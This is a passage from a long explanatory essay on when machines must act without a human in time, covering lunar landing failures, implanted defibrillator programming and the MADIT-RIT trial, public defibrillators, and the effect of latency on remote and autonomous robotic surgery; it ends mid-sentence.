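The delay is still too long for steering. A lander that is falling at 50 m/s drops another 130 m during one round trip, so a controller would always be correcting a situation that had passed. Trying to correct faster makes matters worse. In the simplest model, a controller sees an error x and removes it at a rate proportional to its size, but acts on information that is τ seconds old:

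dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the correction. If k × τ is greater than about 1.57, each correction overshoots by more than the last. To prevent any overshoot, k × τ must stay below about 0.37. With a delay τ of 2.6 seconds, removing most of an error then takes about seven seconds or longer, even if the controller reacts instantly. This is far too slow just before touchdown, so the lander's own computer has to control the engine and keep the craft upright.

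The same argument does not apply to every decision during a landing. A judgement such as "the height reading must be wrong" has to be made only once, so a delay of 2.6 seconds matters little. For Hakuto-R the difficulty was H, the time a person needs. The flight had looked normal up to the planned moment of landing. Controllers would have had to realise that a height of zero was false, decide which data to trust, and send a command that made the lander accept its rangefinder again. The lander would also have needed enough fuel to descend another 5 km and brake a second time. ispace's account does not include how much fuel was left when the error could first have been noticed, so it is hard to tell whether a quick and well-prepared team could have saved the mission, though an improvised rescue would probably have failed.

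Apollo 11 had a crew, and Neil Armstrong took over the choice of landing point to get past the boulder field. Calling the landing "manual" is slightly misleading, because the computer still helped control the engine and the craft's tilt while Armstrong directed where it went. The search used up fuel, and Mission Control called out the seconds left before he would have to land or abort.

Armstrong had enough fuel to take time to look and choose a landing spot, and through the window he could see the ground without relying on the computer's estimate. Somebody at a window of Hakuto-R would have seen that the ground was kilometres away. But carrying a crew as a safeguard is expensive and risks lives in a landing that would otherwise endanger only equipment. For most robotic missions it makes more sense to improve the software and accept that some landers will crash.

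### Responsibility and repairs

Neither investigation treated the software as having made its own choice. The Schiaparelli board named four root causes: a poor parachute model, the handling of the saturated sensor, too little preparation for faults, and failures in managing subcontractors and accepting their hardware. It called the long-lasting flag the fundamental cause of the crash. The prime contractor had not specified how long the flag should last, and nobody measured its duration when the unit arrived. Ball and colleagues identify Thales Alenia Space Italy as the head of the industrial consortium.

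The board also looked beyond the contractors. Money was short throughout the project, so the plan for backup electronics was dropped during development. Launch windows for Mars come only every 26 months, and the pressure to meet the 2016 window encouraged shortcuts in the work on fault detection and recovery. The board did not divide the blame among ESA and the companies or single out any person. ESA called the inquiry independent and external in *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, but ESA's Inspector General chaired it, and five of the board's eleven members were current or former ESA staff. The board's criticism was still specific and often severe, and its members included a senior engineer from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

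The inquiry board for ESA's Schiaparelli lander made 16 recommendations, including simple checks on whether a calculated value is physically possible. A height can't be negative, for example, and can't change from 3.7 km to below ground within a second. The board also asked for a backup way to land with degraded data, and for tests of the worst combinations of conditions as well as random ones. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent* reported that the engineers had already chosen a different inertial unit for the follow-up mission. They planned to keep the same radar and much of the guidance design, so the board wanted NASA's laboratory to review the new parachute model.

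No outside board published a comparable inquiry into Hakuto-R. ispace investigated its own mission, which is weaker scrutiny, although the company had little to gain by admitting that its software and simulations were at fault. It accepted overall responsibility for managing the programme, including the change of landing site. Its customers lost the equipment they had put on board. ispace promised to revise the software and simulate a wider range of landing conditions for its next two missions.

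### The landings of 2025 and 2026

Three commercial landers tried to reach the Moon's surface in 2025. Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed in March, and Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, describes it as the first completely successful commercial Moon landing mission. Like the others, it had no crew and no pilot on Earth, so its success shows that a computer can land on the Moon by itself, despite the failures of the period.

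Athena, a lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines, came down in the same month about 160 km from the lunar south pole and tipped over, as Qubit's *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t a Hold legértékesebb* (2026) recounts. The company later said that noise had disturbed the laser altimeter's readings and that long shadows in the low sunlight had made craters hard to match with the images stored on board. The altimeter noise is a sensor problem, but the difficulty matching craters is closer to a wrong onboard decision, because the software can fail to recognise what the camera shows even when the camera works perfectly. Perseverance's engineers had avoided that difficulty by choosing an arrival time when the sun was at a suitable height. This isn't possible near the lunar pole, where the sun never rises far above the horizon.

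ispace's second lander, Resilience, made a hard landing on 5 June 2025, according to LROC's *ispace Mission 2 SMBC x HAKUTO-R Venture Moon Impact Site*, which shows the dark mark it left on the surface. ispace traced this crash to the hardware of the laser rangefinder, which delivered usable readings too late for the lander to slow down. On Hakuto-R the software had rejected good readings, while on Resilience the good readings did not arrive in time. The second crash therefore says little about whether ispace had repaired the fault that caused the first. It does show why the designers of Hakuto-R had worried about a broken rangefinder in the first place.

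The following year added little to this record. NASA had hoped for up to four robotic landings under its commercial programme in 2026, but *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) found that none of the four landers had launched by 26 October. Only Griffin-1 was still aiming to launch that year. China called off its Chang'e-7 launch in August, hours before lift-off, and *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reported a delay until 2027. Blue Origin's first Blue Moon lander had slipped to early 2027.

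Griffin-1, Chang'e-7 and Blue Moon are all bound for the Moon's south polar region, where the terrain and light are more difficult than near the equator. Qubit noted in September 2026 that no spacecraft had yet made a soft landing at the pole itself.

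## Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and can stop a lethal rhythm with an electric shock. A doctor usually places it under the skin below the collarbone and runs a wire, called a lead, through a vein into the heart. The device has only its sensor readings to go by, and a strange reading may come from real danger or from a bad measurement. The engineers of Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R faced the same problem and failed to solve it. A patient can die if the ICD fails to act, and may get a painful shock while fully awake if it acts without need.

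### The time available

In ventricular fibrillation, the electrical activity of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, becomes so disorganised that they stop pumping effectively within seconds. *Ventricular fibrillation dynamics reveal regional asymmetry in resilience to cardiac arrest* attributes about 300,000 deaths a year in the United States to the condition.

When the heart suddenly stops pumping, people begin to lose consciousness about 8 seconds after the last beat, according to *Timing of Circulatory and Neurological Events in Syncope* (van Dijk, van Rossum and Thijs, 2020). They usually notice nothing for the first three or four seconds. That leaves a patient four or five seconds to respond, which is enough time to lie down but hardly enough to consider a medical decision.

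The deadline for saving the patient's life comes later and is less sharp. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who collapsed with ventricular fibrillation in front of witnesses outside hospital. None of them had an ICD. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive. If that rate is constant, ten extra minutes correspond to a drop of nearly half (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). The researchers adjusted for age, place and early resuscitation, but the study was observational, so late shocks may not explain the whole decline.

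Most of these patients received chest compressions before the ambulance came, and compressions slow the fall in the chance of survival. *Hands-On Defibrillation Skills of Pediatric Acute Care Providers* cites a fall of 7 to 10% a minute without resuscitation and 3 to 4% with it. Someone who collapses alone has nobody there to give compressions or call an ambulance.

A person could in principle give the shock in time, and ambulance crews often do. But the patient is unconscious and cannot do it, and a trained person with a defibrillator may not be nearby within a few minutes. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* reports that even in hospitals, more than 30% of first shocks came after the two-minute limit used by an American registry. An ICD avoids the wait for a rescuer because it is already implanted in the patient.

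### From heartbeat to shock

An ICD also detects fast rhythms other than ventricular fibrillation. One is ventricular tachycardia, which also starts in the ventricles but is more organised. It may cause collapse, turn into ventricular fibrillation or stop by itself. Other fast rhythms start above the ventricles, and a shock is usually the wrong response to them. They include atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers, and the normal rise in heart rate when someone runs.

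*Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) explains how Boston Scientific's devices tell these rhythms apart. Its authors all work for the company. Other manufacturers' devices differ in the details.

1. **Sensing.** Electrodes in the heart pick up a small voltage at each beat, and circuits amplify and filter it. After each beat in the right ventricle the device ignores signals for 135 milliseconds so that it doesn't count the same beat twice. It then becomes gradually more sensitive, because the signals in fibrillation can be very weak.
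2. **Counting.** The device measures the interval from each beat to the next and compares it with a limit that the doctor has set. It declares an episode when 8 of the last 10 intervals are short. The episode continues as long as at least 6 of the last 10 are short, so a few missed beats do not cancel it.
3. **Waiting.** A timer runs for a programmed number of seconds. If the rhythm slows enough, the timer returns to zero.
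4. **Telling rhythms apart.** When the timer ends, the device can check whether the rhythm began suddenly, as ventricular tachycardia tends to, or gradually, as in exercise. It can check whether the beats are regular, since atrial fibrillation makes them irregular. It can also compare the shape of the signal with a stored recording of the patient's normal beat. With a lead in the upper chambers as well, it can compare the two rates. If the ventricles are beating faster than the upper chambers, the rhythm comes from the ventricles and the device treats it.
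5. **Pacing.** For many tachycardias the device first sends a burst of small pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm. Ventricular tachycardia often comes from an electrical wave that circles round a scar. The pulses can reach the tissue ahead of the wave and block its path, usually without pain.
6. **Charging.** If pacing fails, or the rhythm is too fast to wait, the device charges its capacitors for a shock. This takes several seconds.
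7. **Checking again and shocking.** Before the shock, the device can check whether the fast rhythm is still there. Doctors can switch this check off for ventricular shocks, and the device is then committed to the shock once it has charged.

The device treats by default. The checks in step 4 can only hold treatment back, and if the device has no stored recording of the normal beat, it counts the shape as abnormal. Doctors can also set a second timer that overrides the checks if the fast rate goes on too long. *Early Experience with the Subcutaneous ICD* describes a device whose lead lies under the skin rather than in the heart. It examines the type of rhythm in one range of heart rates, but in a higher range it skips these checks and acts on the rate alone.

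These tests are fixed rules with adjustable limits, and the device takes only a recording of a normal beat from the patient's own data. A classifier trained on many recordings might separate the rhythms better, but someone would still have to decide what level of certainty to require before allowing a shock.

### Two episodes, beat by beat

*Prospective study of continuous rhythm monitoring* sets out a typical programme for patients with a weakened heart after a heart attack. The device treats intervals under 250 milliseconds as ventricular fibrillation and intervals of 250 to 320 as ventricular tachycardia. In both ranges, 30 of the last 40 intervals must be short. To convert an interval into a heart rate:

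beats per minute = 60,000 ÷ interval in milliseconds

The two limits therefore correspond to 240 and about 188 beats per minute.

Suppose a patient's heart suddenly begins to beat regularly at 200 beats a minute, or once every 300 milliseconds. The device counts 30 of these short intervals, which takes 9 seconds. It then sends eight pulses, one every 264 milliseconds (88% of the interval), which takes just over two seconds. If the pulses work, the episode is over after about 11 seconds and the patient may have felt little more than a flutter. If they fail, the device charges and gives a shock.

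In the second episode, the heart goes into fibrillation with intervals of 200 milliseconds, so detection takes 30 × 0.2 = 6 seconds. If charging and checking take another nine seconds, as in a case discussed below, the shock comes 15 seconds after the start. The patient has probably fainted by then. The doctor who chose these settings accepted a faint in return for more certainty, because a shock at 15 seconds still comes much sooner than any outside help.

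Some devices save time by pacing the heart while they charge for a shock. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* describes a device that does this if none of the last eight intervals between heartbeats is shorter than 240 milliseconds. The burst of pacing ends about 69% of the tachycardias it is meant to treat. The device then checks the next five beats to determine whether the shock is still needed.

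### Missed rhythms and needless shocks

A shock is called inappropriate when the patient had no dangerous ventricular rhythm. Rhythms from above the ventricles accounted for more than 80% of such shocks in the MADIT II trial, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. The device can also count one beat as two, or register electrical noise from a damaged lead as a rapid heartbeat. Some Medtronic devices check for such noise by comparing the lead's signal with one measured over a wider area, where the noise should not appear.

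Patients in MADIT II who had received inappropriate shocks were about twice as likely to die. Some of that difference may come from their illness, since sicker hearts are more prone to atrial fibrillation. But shocks can injure heart muscle or set off new arrhythmias, and they leave some patients anxious about the next one.

The check before the shock does not catch every false alarm. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man with atrial fibrillation whose device counted 12 fast beats and began to charge. The fast rhythm stopped during charging, but the device still delivered its 36-joule shock. His doctors found no fault in the device or the lead.

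The opposite error nearly occurred in a patient described in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*. The device first classified the tachycardia as harmless. When the rhythm changed, it corrected the classification and began pacing. After the second burst of pacing, the tachycardia turned into ventricular fibrillation. The device missed some of the weak signals, failed to recognise the fibrillation and paced twice more. A separate safety feature then lowered the number of beats required for detection, and a shock restored the heartbeat nine seconds after detection.

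A lower rate limit or a shorter wait catches more dangerous rhythms but also more harmless ones, so doctors cannot eliminate both errors by adjusting one setting. At first, doctors strongly favoured quick treatment. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they thought low limits and short detection times were necessary to prevent sudden death, although they knew that these settings produced more inappropriate shocks.

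A simple calculation makes that practice look reasonable. Let p be the probability that the rhythm is lethal, M the harm if it is lethal and the device does nothing, and S the harm of a needless shock. The device should treat if

p × M > (1 − p) × S

If M is 100 times S, treating now is better than never treating whenever p is above about 1%. But the device can usually wait ten seconds and look again, so the harm to weigh against a needless shock is that of a ten-second delay. At 6% a minute, that delay removes about 1% of the patient's chance of survival, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 1. Immediate treatment would then make sense only if p were above 50%.

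These numbers are illustrative, and the 6% comes from delays of minutes. The harm from the first few seconds of delay may be even smaller. In the Dutch data, the first shock stopped the fibrillation in 95% of patients who got it within two minutes of the call and in 93% of those who waited four to five minutes. But a longer wait makes the patient more likely to faint, possibly while driving or standing on a staircase.

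### The MADIT-RIT trial

The Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy (MADIT-RIT) tested whether doctors should program devices to wait longer before starting treatment or to ignore slower rhythms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the ICD. The patients had a high risk of a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia but had not yet had one, a use of the ICD known as primary prevention. The table gives the settings as the delay between recognising a fast rhythm and starting treatment, as listed by Zanker and colleagues.

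| Programming | 170–199 beats/min | 200–249 beats/min | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| High-rate | No treatment, recording only | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Delayed | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s |

At 220 beats a minute, the device needs about 2.2 seconds to count eight short intervals. With conventional programming, it began treatment about 3 seconds after the rhythm started, compared with about 5 seconds with high-rate programming and about 14 with delayed programming. At 180 beats a minute, the high-rate group received no treatment.

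Arthur Moss presented the results in 2012, after an average follow-up of 1.4 years. In the next table, "therapy" covers both pacing and shocks, and the percentages show how many patients received it at least once.

| Programming | Patients | Inappropriate therapy | Appropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
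| Delayed | 486 | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

Both new settings cut inappropriate therapy by more than three quarters. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event in two groups over time, was 0.21 for the high-rate group against the conventional one and 0.24 for the delayed group. For death from any cause, the ratios were 0.45 for the high-rate group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 for the delayed group (0.30 to 1.02). The reduction in deaths is unlikely to be due to chance in the high-rate group, but it could be in the delayed group.

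The result for inappropriate therapy is strong because the difference was large and the researchers had designed the trial to measure it. The result for deaths is weaker because there were only 71, and a few more or fewer in one group would have changed the ratios noticeably. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the findings "hypothesis generating" and in need of further study. Boston Scientific paid for the trial, which used its devices.

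### Why waiting helped

Appropriate therapy fell from 22% to 9% in one new group and 6% in the other, without the many additional deaths that would be expected if every treated ventricular tachycardia had been about to kill the patient. The American College of Cardiology inferred that many of the slower tachycardias end by themselves. A device that waits only one second treats these episodes and records a success, even though they would have ended without treatment if it had waited 12 or 60 seconds.

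An appropriate shock therefore does not necessarily save a life. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* argues that, for defibrillators generally, stopping a tachycardia proves that the treatment works technically, but not that the patient would otherwise have died. This also makes it harder to judge a trained classifier by how often it agrees with cardiologists on the type of rhythm, because it could identify every rhythm correctly and still treat many patients who needed no treatment.

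Fewer treatments might also have reduced deaths directly. Doctors had worried mainly about unnecessary shocks, but the American College of Cardiology noted that the trial raised concern about unnecessary pacing too. The patient whose tachycardia became fibrillation after a second burst shows how pacing can do harm, but one case can't show how often it does. The trial did not establish which of these mechanisms, if any, explained the lower mortality.

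In an editorial on the trial, Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, urged doctors to stop favouring quick treatment and adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", Stuart reports in *AHA*. He accepted that this would miss some important arrhythmias, but argued that more patients would survive overall.

### Later evidence and current settings

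Other studies support the finding on needless treatment. In the earlier PREPARE study, 9% of patients with longer detection and less aggressive settings had shocks in the first year, compared with 17% of those with older settings, and fainting from arrhythmias did not increase. The ADVANCE III trial, published after MADIT-RIT, randomly assigned patients to devices that needed either 18 of 24 or 30 of 40 short intervals. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports fewer inappropriate shocks with the longer count and no greater risk of fainting.

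Doctors went further in a registry of more than 500 primary-prevention patients, programming the defibrillators with a single treatment range above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of patients a year received inappropriate therapy, and *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports no deaths that doctors attributed to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so it provides weaker evidence than the randomised trials.

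Professional societies from four regions agreed on common advice in 2015. For the *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE expert consensus statement* (Wilkoff, Fauchier and colleagues, 2016), 35 committee members voted on 32 recommendations, each of which needed more than 80% support. For primary prevention, the societies advise doctors to set the device's treatment threshold at 185 to 200 beats a minute and to have it wait until a fast rhythm has lasted 6 to 12 seconds or 30 intervals before treating it.

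Doctors then reported cases in which devices with the recommended settings had failed to treat lethal rhythms. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the settings for individual manufacturers' devices to make such failures rarer, but kept the general approach. They pointed out that patients who are spared a needless shock never find out, whereas a failure to treat leaves a detailed recording. Case reports therefore make waiting look more dangerous than it is, so the committee gave more weight to randomised trials and large registries.

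This reasoning is sound for a general policy but offers less guidance for patients who differ from those in the trials. MADIT-RIT did not include people who had already survived a dangerous arrhythmia. Zanker and colleagues recommend programming these patients' devices individually, with the treatment limit at least 10 beats a minute below the rate of an earlier tachycardia if the doctor knows it. Many older devices also still have settings from before the trials, which will remain until someone changes them.

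With current programming, about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. The paper proposes asking the patient through a phone app before the device acts. This is attractive for slower tachycardias, because a patient who can answer is conscious and can probably wait. But the device could not require an answer before every treatment, because the patients who most need a shock cannot reply. It would have to act when it received no response.

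### What the doctor and the patient decide

During an episode the device acts without human input, so people make the important decisions before and after it. A doctor and patient first decide whether to implant the device, and the patient's consent has to cover shocks that may come years later without warning. The doctor then chooses the rate limits, the waiting times and the order of treatments. These choices depend on how many needless shocks are worth accepting to avoid one missed arrhythmia, and patients may reasonably differ on that. Stiles and colleagues say that their recommendations should not replace a decision that doctor and patient reach together.

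After an episode, the doctor can check what the device did, because it stores the heart's signals with marks showing how it classified each beat. Boston Scientific's devices also store how closely the beats matched the patient's normal ones, as a percentage. If the match is above a limit, usually 94%, the device treats the rhythm as harmless. If a patient's harmless episodes scored 96% and the dangerous ones 80%, a limit of 90% would separate them. If the scores for the two kinds of episode overlap, no limit can separate them, and the doctor has to decide which error to risk.

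A person can also suspend treatment in an emergency. On most models, holding a strong magnet over the device stops it from detecting fast rhythms until the magnet is removed, although the response depends on the model and its settings. Staff may do this when a damaged lead causes repeated needless shocks, or during surgery, when electrical instruments can produce signals that resemble a fast heartbeat. The magnet lets people prevent further shocks, but hardly ever the first one. It also leaves the patient unprotected, so somebody with an external defibrillator should be present.

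### Switching off the shocks

The case for an ICD can change when a patient is dying, even though the device works as before. Someone with terminal cancer or heart failure may develop arrhythmias in the last days or hours, and the device may respond with repeated shocks. The arrhythmia may be just as lethal, and there is still as little time to treat it. But leaving it untreated may no longer be worse, because the patient may prefer a sudden death to a slower one with painful shocks.

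Doctors can turn off the shocks with an external programming device, without surgery or pain. They can leave the pacemaker function on to support a heart that beats too slowly. Turning off the shocks does not itself stop the heart, and the patient may live for days or weeks afterwards. For that reason, the Heart Rhythm Society regards deactivation at a patient's request as ending an unwanted treatment, not as assisted suicide.

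Some patients and clinicians find this distinction hard to accept, particularly if the device has saved the patient before. Once it is switched off, the patient may also die from an arrhythmia they might have survived. But competent patients may refuse a shock from an ambulance crew, and it is difficult to see why they should lose that right because the defibrillator is inside them.

The harder problem is when to discuss deactivation. Staff can follow an order not to attempt resuscitation, but the device can still deliver shocks until someone reprogrammes it. The same is true of an advance care directive, in which people record their wishes about future treatment. If doctors put off the discussion until the patient is confused or unconscious, relatives may have to decide in a hurry, perhaps after the first shock. A magnet can then stop further shocks at home until someone arrives to reprogramme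 the device. It is kinder to discuss deactivation when the doctor first explains the device, and again as the illness progresses.

### Public defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device kept in stations, offices and sports halls. A bystander sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. If its algorithm finds a rhythm that a shock can treat, the device charges and prompts the bystander to press a button. Otherwise the button does nothing. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes these "automated" devices from fully "automatic" ones, which give the shock themselves.

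An AED with a button nominally keeps a human in the loop, since no shock occurs until a person presses it, but the algorithm makes the medical decision. Few bystanders could read a heart tracing, and they cannot give a shock that the algorithm has ruled out. They can still contribute facts that the device lacks. They can see that the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally, and make sure that nobody is touching the patient when the shock comes.

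An ICD has no bystander to help it and cannot directly detect whether the patient has collapsed or is climbing a hill, so it needs more elaborate checks and a longer wait before giving a shock. A needless shock from an AED also has somewhat different consequences, because a bystander should attach one only to someone already unconscious.

In the study by Stieglis and colleagues, an AED gave the first shock to 62% of the patients. For 49 of them it did so before anyone had called the emergency services, and the shock stopped the fibrillation in 47. These patients had people nearby who acted quickly. A person with an ICD has the same chance of an early shock when alone or asleep, but the device may occasionally give one by mistake.

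## Surgical robots and the delay in remote surgery

Most surgical robots make no decisions. A surgeon sits at a console, usually close to the patient, watches video from a camera inside the body and moves a pair of handles, and the robot's arms copy the movements. Surgeons used the da Vinci, the best-known of these robots, in about 3.15 million operations in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*).

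The console and the arms exchange only data, so the surgeon can work from another city. Unlike an implanted defibrillator, which has to act without a doctor, a surgical robot normally has a surgeon in charge throughout the operation, so letting it act by itself requires a specific reason. One possible reason is that the patient is so far away that the communication delay makes the surgeon's control unreliable.

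### How delay affects a surgeon's hands

When a remote surgeon moves a handle, the instrument follows after a short delay, and the video of its movement takes more time to come back. Surgeons reach a target about as quickly as usual when the total delay is small, but when it is longer they correct too late and the instrument swings back and forth around the target, according to research summarised in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*. Someone steering a Moon lander from Earth would have the same problem.

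*Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022) measured how delay affected 34 people, from medical students to senior surgeons. Earlier experiments had used stationary targets, but organs move with breathing and heartbeat, so the researchers mounted the targets on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute. The table shows how long the tasks took.

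| Task | No delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put forceps into nine holes in order, one hand | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s |
| Lift a rope by its marked points, two hands | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s |
| Move five sticks, one hand | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s |
| Pass six rings from hand to hand | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s |

A delay of 70 ms, which the researchers considered typical for a connection within one country, made people 13 to 24% slower. At 150 ms they were 36 to 56% slower. Mistakes such as dropped rings also became more common, with a steep rise between 200 and 300 ms. At shorter delays, people may have limited their mistakes by working more slowly.

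The researchers recommended a limit of 100 ms. At that delay, five experienced robotic surgeons were about as fast as students and junior doctors who had never led an operation and were working without a delay. Matching the speed of beginners is a modest standard for surgery. Participants also faced the shortest delays first, so practice may have hidden part of the effect.

Experiments with still targets had produced delay limits of 200, 250, 300 and even 500 ms. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes Canadian tests over land and satellite links in which the effect of delay became pronounced only above 400 ms. The researchers put the tolerable maximum at about 600 ms. In another study, participants could not complete their tasks when the delay exceeded 800 ms.

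A test on pigs came closer to real surgery. Sixteen surgeons, half of them trainees, worked with added delays of up to 200 ms. Their operating times did not differ significantly, but a test with so few surgeons could easily have missed a moderate slowdown. *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* reports that the supervising surgeons tended to give lower ratings to delays of 150 ms or more.

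Control worsens gradually as the delay grows, so no single threshold separates safe from unsafe. On moving targets, surgeons slow down even at delays below 100 ms and make many more mistakes above 200 ms. By 600 to 800 ms, direct control is unreliable even for fairly simple tasks.

### Remote operations on patients

In September 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg with a robot called ZEUS. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* reports that the delay was 155 ms and that the operation took 54 minutes, without complications. The team, which also operated remotely on six pigs, concluded that surgeons could accept a delay of up to 330 ms, although the delay in its own operations averaged less than half that. Another team later reported 21 operations between two hospitals in Ontario, with delays of 135 to 140 ms.

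The first randomised trial appeared only in January 2026. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 patients in China with prostate cancer or a kidney tumour to a remote or a local surgeon. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and round-trip network latency averaged 20 to 47.5 ms, depending on the route. Nine patients withdrew. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The only failure occurred before anaesthesia, when equipment crushed a cable and the hospital postponed the operation.

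The researchers tested whether remote surgery lowered the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points and found a 99% probability that it did not. A loss of nearly 10 points would still matter a great deal to patients. None of the 32 operations failed, but the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves, though against criteria fixed beforehand, and one researcher worked for the robot's manufacturer.

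A local surgeon could have taken over from a second console in the operating room, but nobody had to. The trial is therefore good evidence that experienced surgeons can operate over a fast, dedicated line. It did not test how well a takeover works in an emergency, or remote surgery in hospitals that have no surgeon to stand by.

Other teams have operated over shorter and longer distances. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* reports a Belgian hysterectomy over 20 km in which the mean latency was 20 ms, yet the remote surgeon felt slightly less in control. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes two Brazilian lung operations in which latency never exceeded 12 ms. The longest route, between Asia and the Middle East, was 28,000 km there and back. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* gives an average latency of 164 ms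 and a maximum of 197 ms for four operations. The local surgeon did not have to take over in any of them. Light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so about 140 ms of that delay would remain on the same route even with perfect equipment.

Network latency is only part of the delay a surgeon experiences. The equipment also has to compress and decompress the camera picture, which took about 50 ms in Nankaku and colleagues' experiment. Adding about 50 ms to the Chinese trial's network latency would give a total delay of 70 to 98 ms, just within the 100 ms limit. The actual total may have been higher, since *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists a total latency of 171 ms for six earlier operations with the same model of robot. Skilled surgeons can evidently work with delays somewhat above 100 ms, but Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds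 in telesurgery*, question whether current clinical claims are too optimistic.

### A patient in orbit, on the Moon or on Mars

On 10 February 2024, surgeons on the ground controlled spaceMIRA, a robot weighing about 900 grams, on the International Space Station. It has one arm with a grasper and one with scissors. University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2024) gives the delay as two-thirds to three-quarters of a second. The participants called the test a "huge success", but they used rubber bands in place of tissue, according to *Space surgery* (2024). The test therefore involved no bleeding, and a missed cut could not have harmed anyone.

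The station orbits about 400 km up, so a direct signal could travel there and back in less than 3 ms. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from the route and the equipment, which engineers can improve. For the Moon and Mars, most of the delay comes from the distance.

If the steering model from the Moon landings roughly applies to surgery, a surgeon needs about 2.7 times the round-trip latency to remove most of an error without overshooting.

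| Patient | Round-trip latency | Shortest correction without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Urumqi, surgeon in Beijing | 0.05 s | 0.13 s |
| Strasbourg, surgeon in New York | 0.155 s | 0.4 s |
| Space Station | About 0.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Moon | 2.6 s | 7 s |
| Mars | 6 to 44 min | 16 min to 2 h |

A surgeon on Earth could not operate on someone on the Moon in the usual way, because the delay is more than three times the 800 ms at which participants failed. The surgeon could move the instrument a few millimetres, wait for the picture and move again, which might be enough to hold tissue aside. This would not work on an organ that moves with the patient's breathing. At 12 breaths a minute, each breath takes five seconds, so the instrument would arrive when the organ was near the opposite end of its movement. Having the surgeon choose each step while the robot steers the instrument is more promising.

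On Mars, even that arrangement fails if something goes wrong during a step, because advice about a bleeding artery would arrive at least six minutes late. The crew would need either a surgeon on board or a robot that can finish the operation without help from Earth. Bringing a surgeon is safer at present, but the surgeon may be the one who falls ill.

### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that does part of a gallbladder removal by itself. To remove a gallbladder, surgeons must close a duct and an artery with clips and cut between the clips. The researchers divided this step into 17 tasks, such as grasping, clipping, cutting and changing tools.

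The software consists of two policies. A policy here is a learned rule for turning camera pictures into the next action. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes how the two work together:

1. The high-level policy produces a task instruction in ordinary language, which states what the robot should do next. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that determines which of the two applies.
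2. The low-level policy receives only the instruction that applies and turns it into movements of the arms.
3. If the arm misses its target, the high-level policy can set the flag and guide it back before the task continues.

The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then recovered. Skilled people make few mistakes, so a robot that only imitates their normal work has few examples of how to recover from one. Because the system uses language, a surgeon can also follow what it is about to do and correct it by speaking.

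The robot then completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders not used in its training. It corrected itself about six times per operation, ZME Science reports. In one case the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and a corrective instruction redirected it to one. The robot still succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position and added a blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

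Recovery is so important because errors add up over a long operation. If each task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

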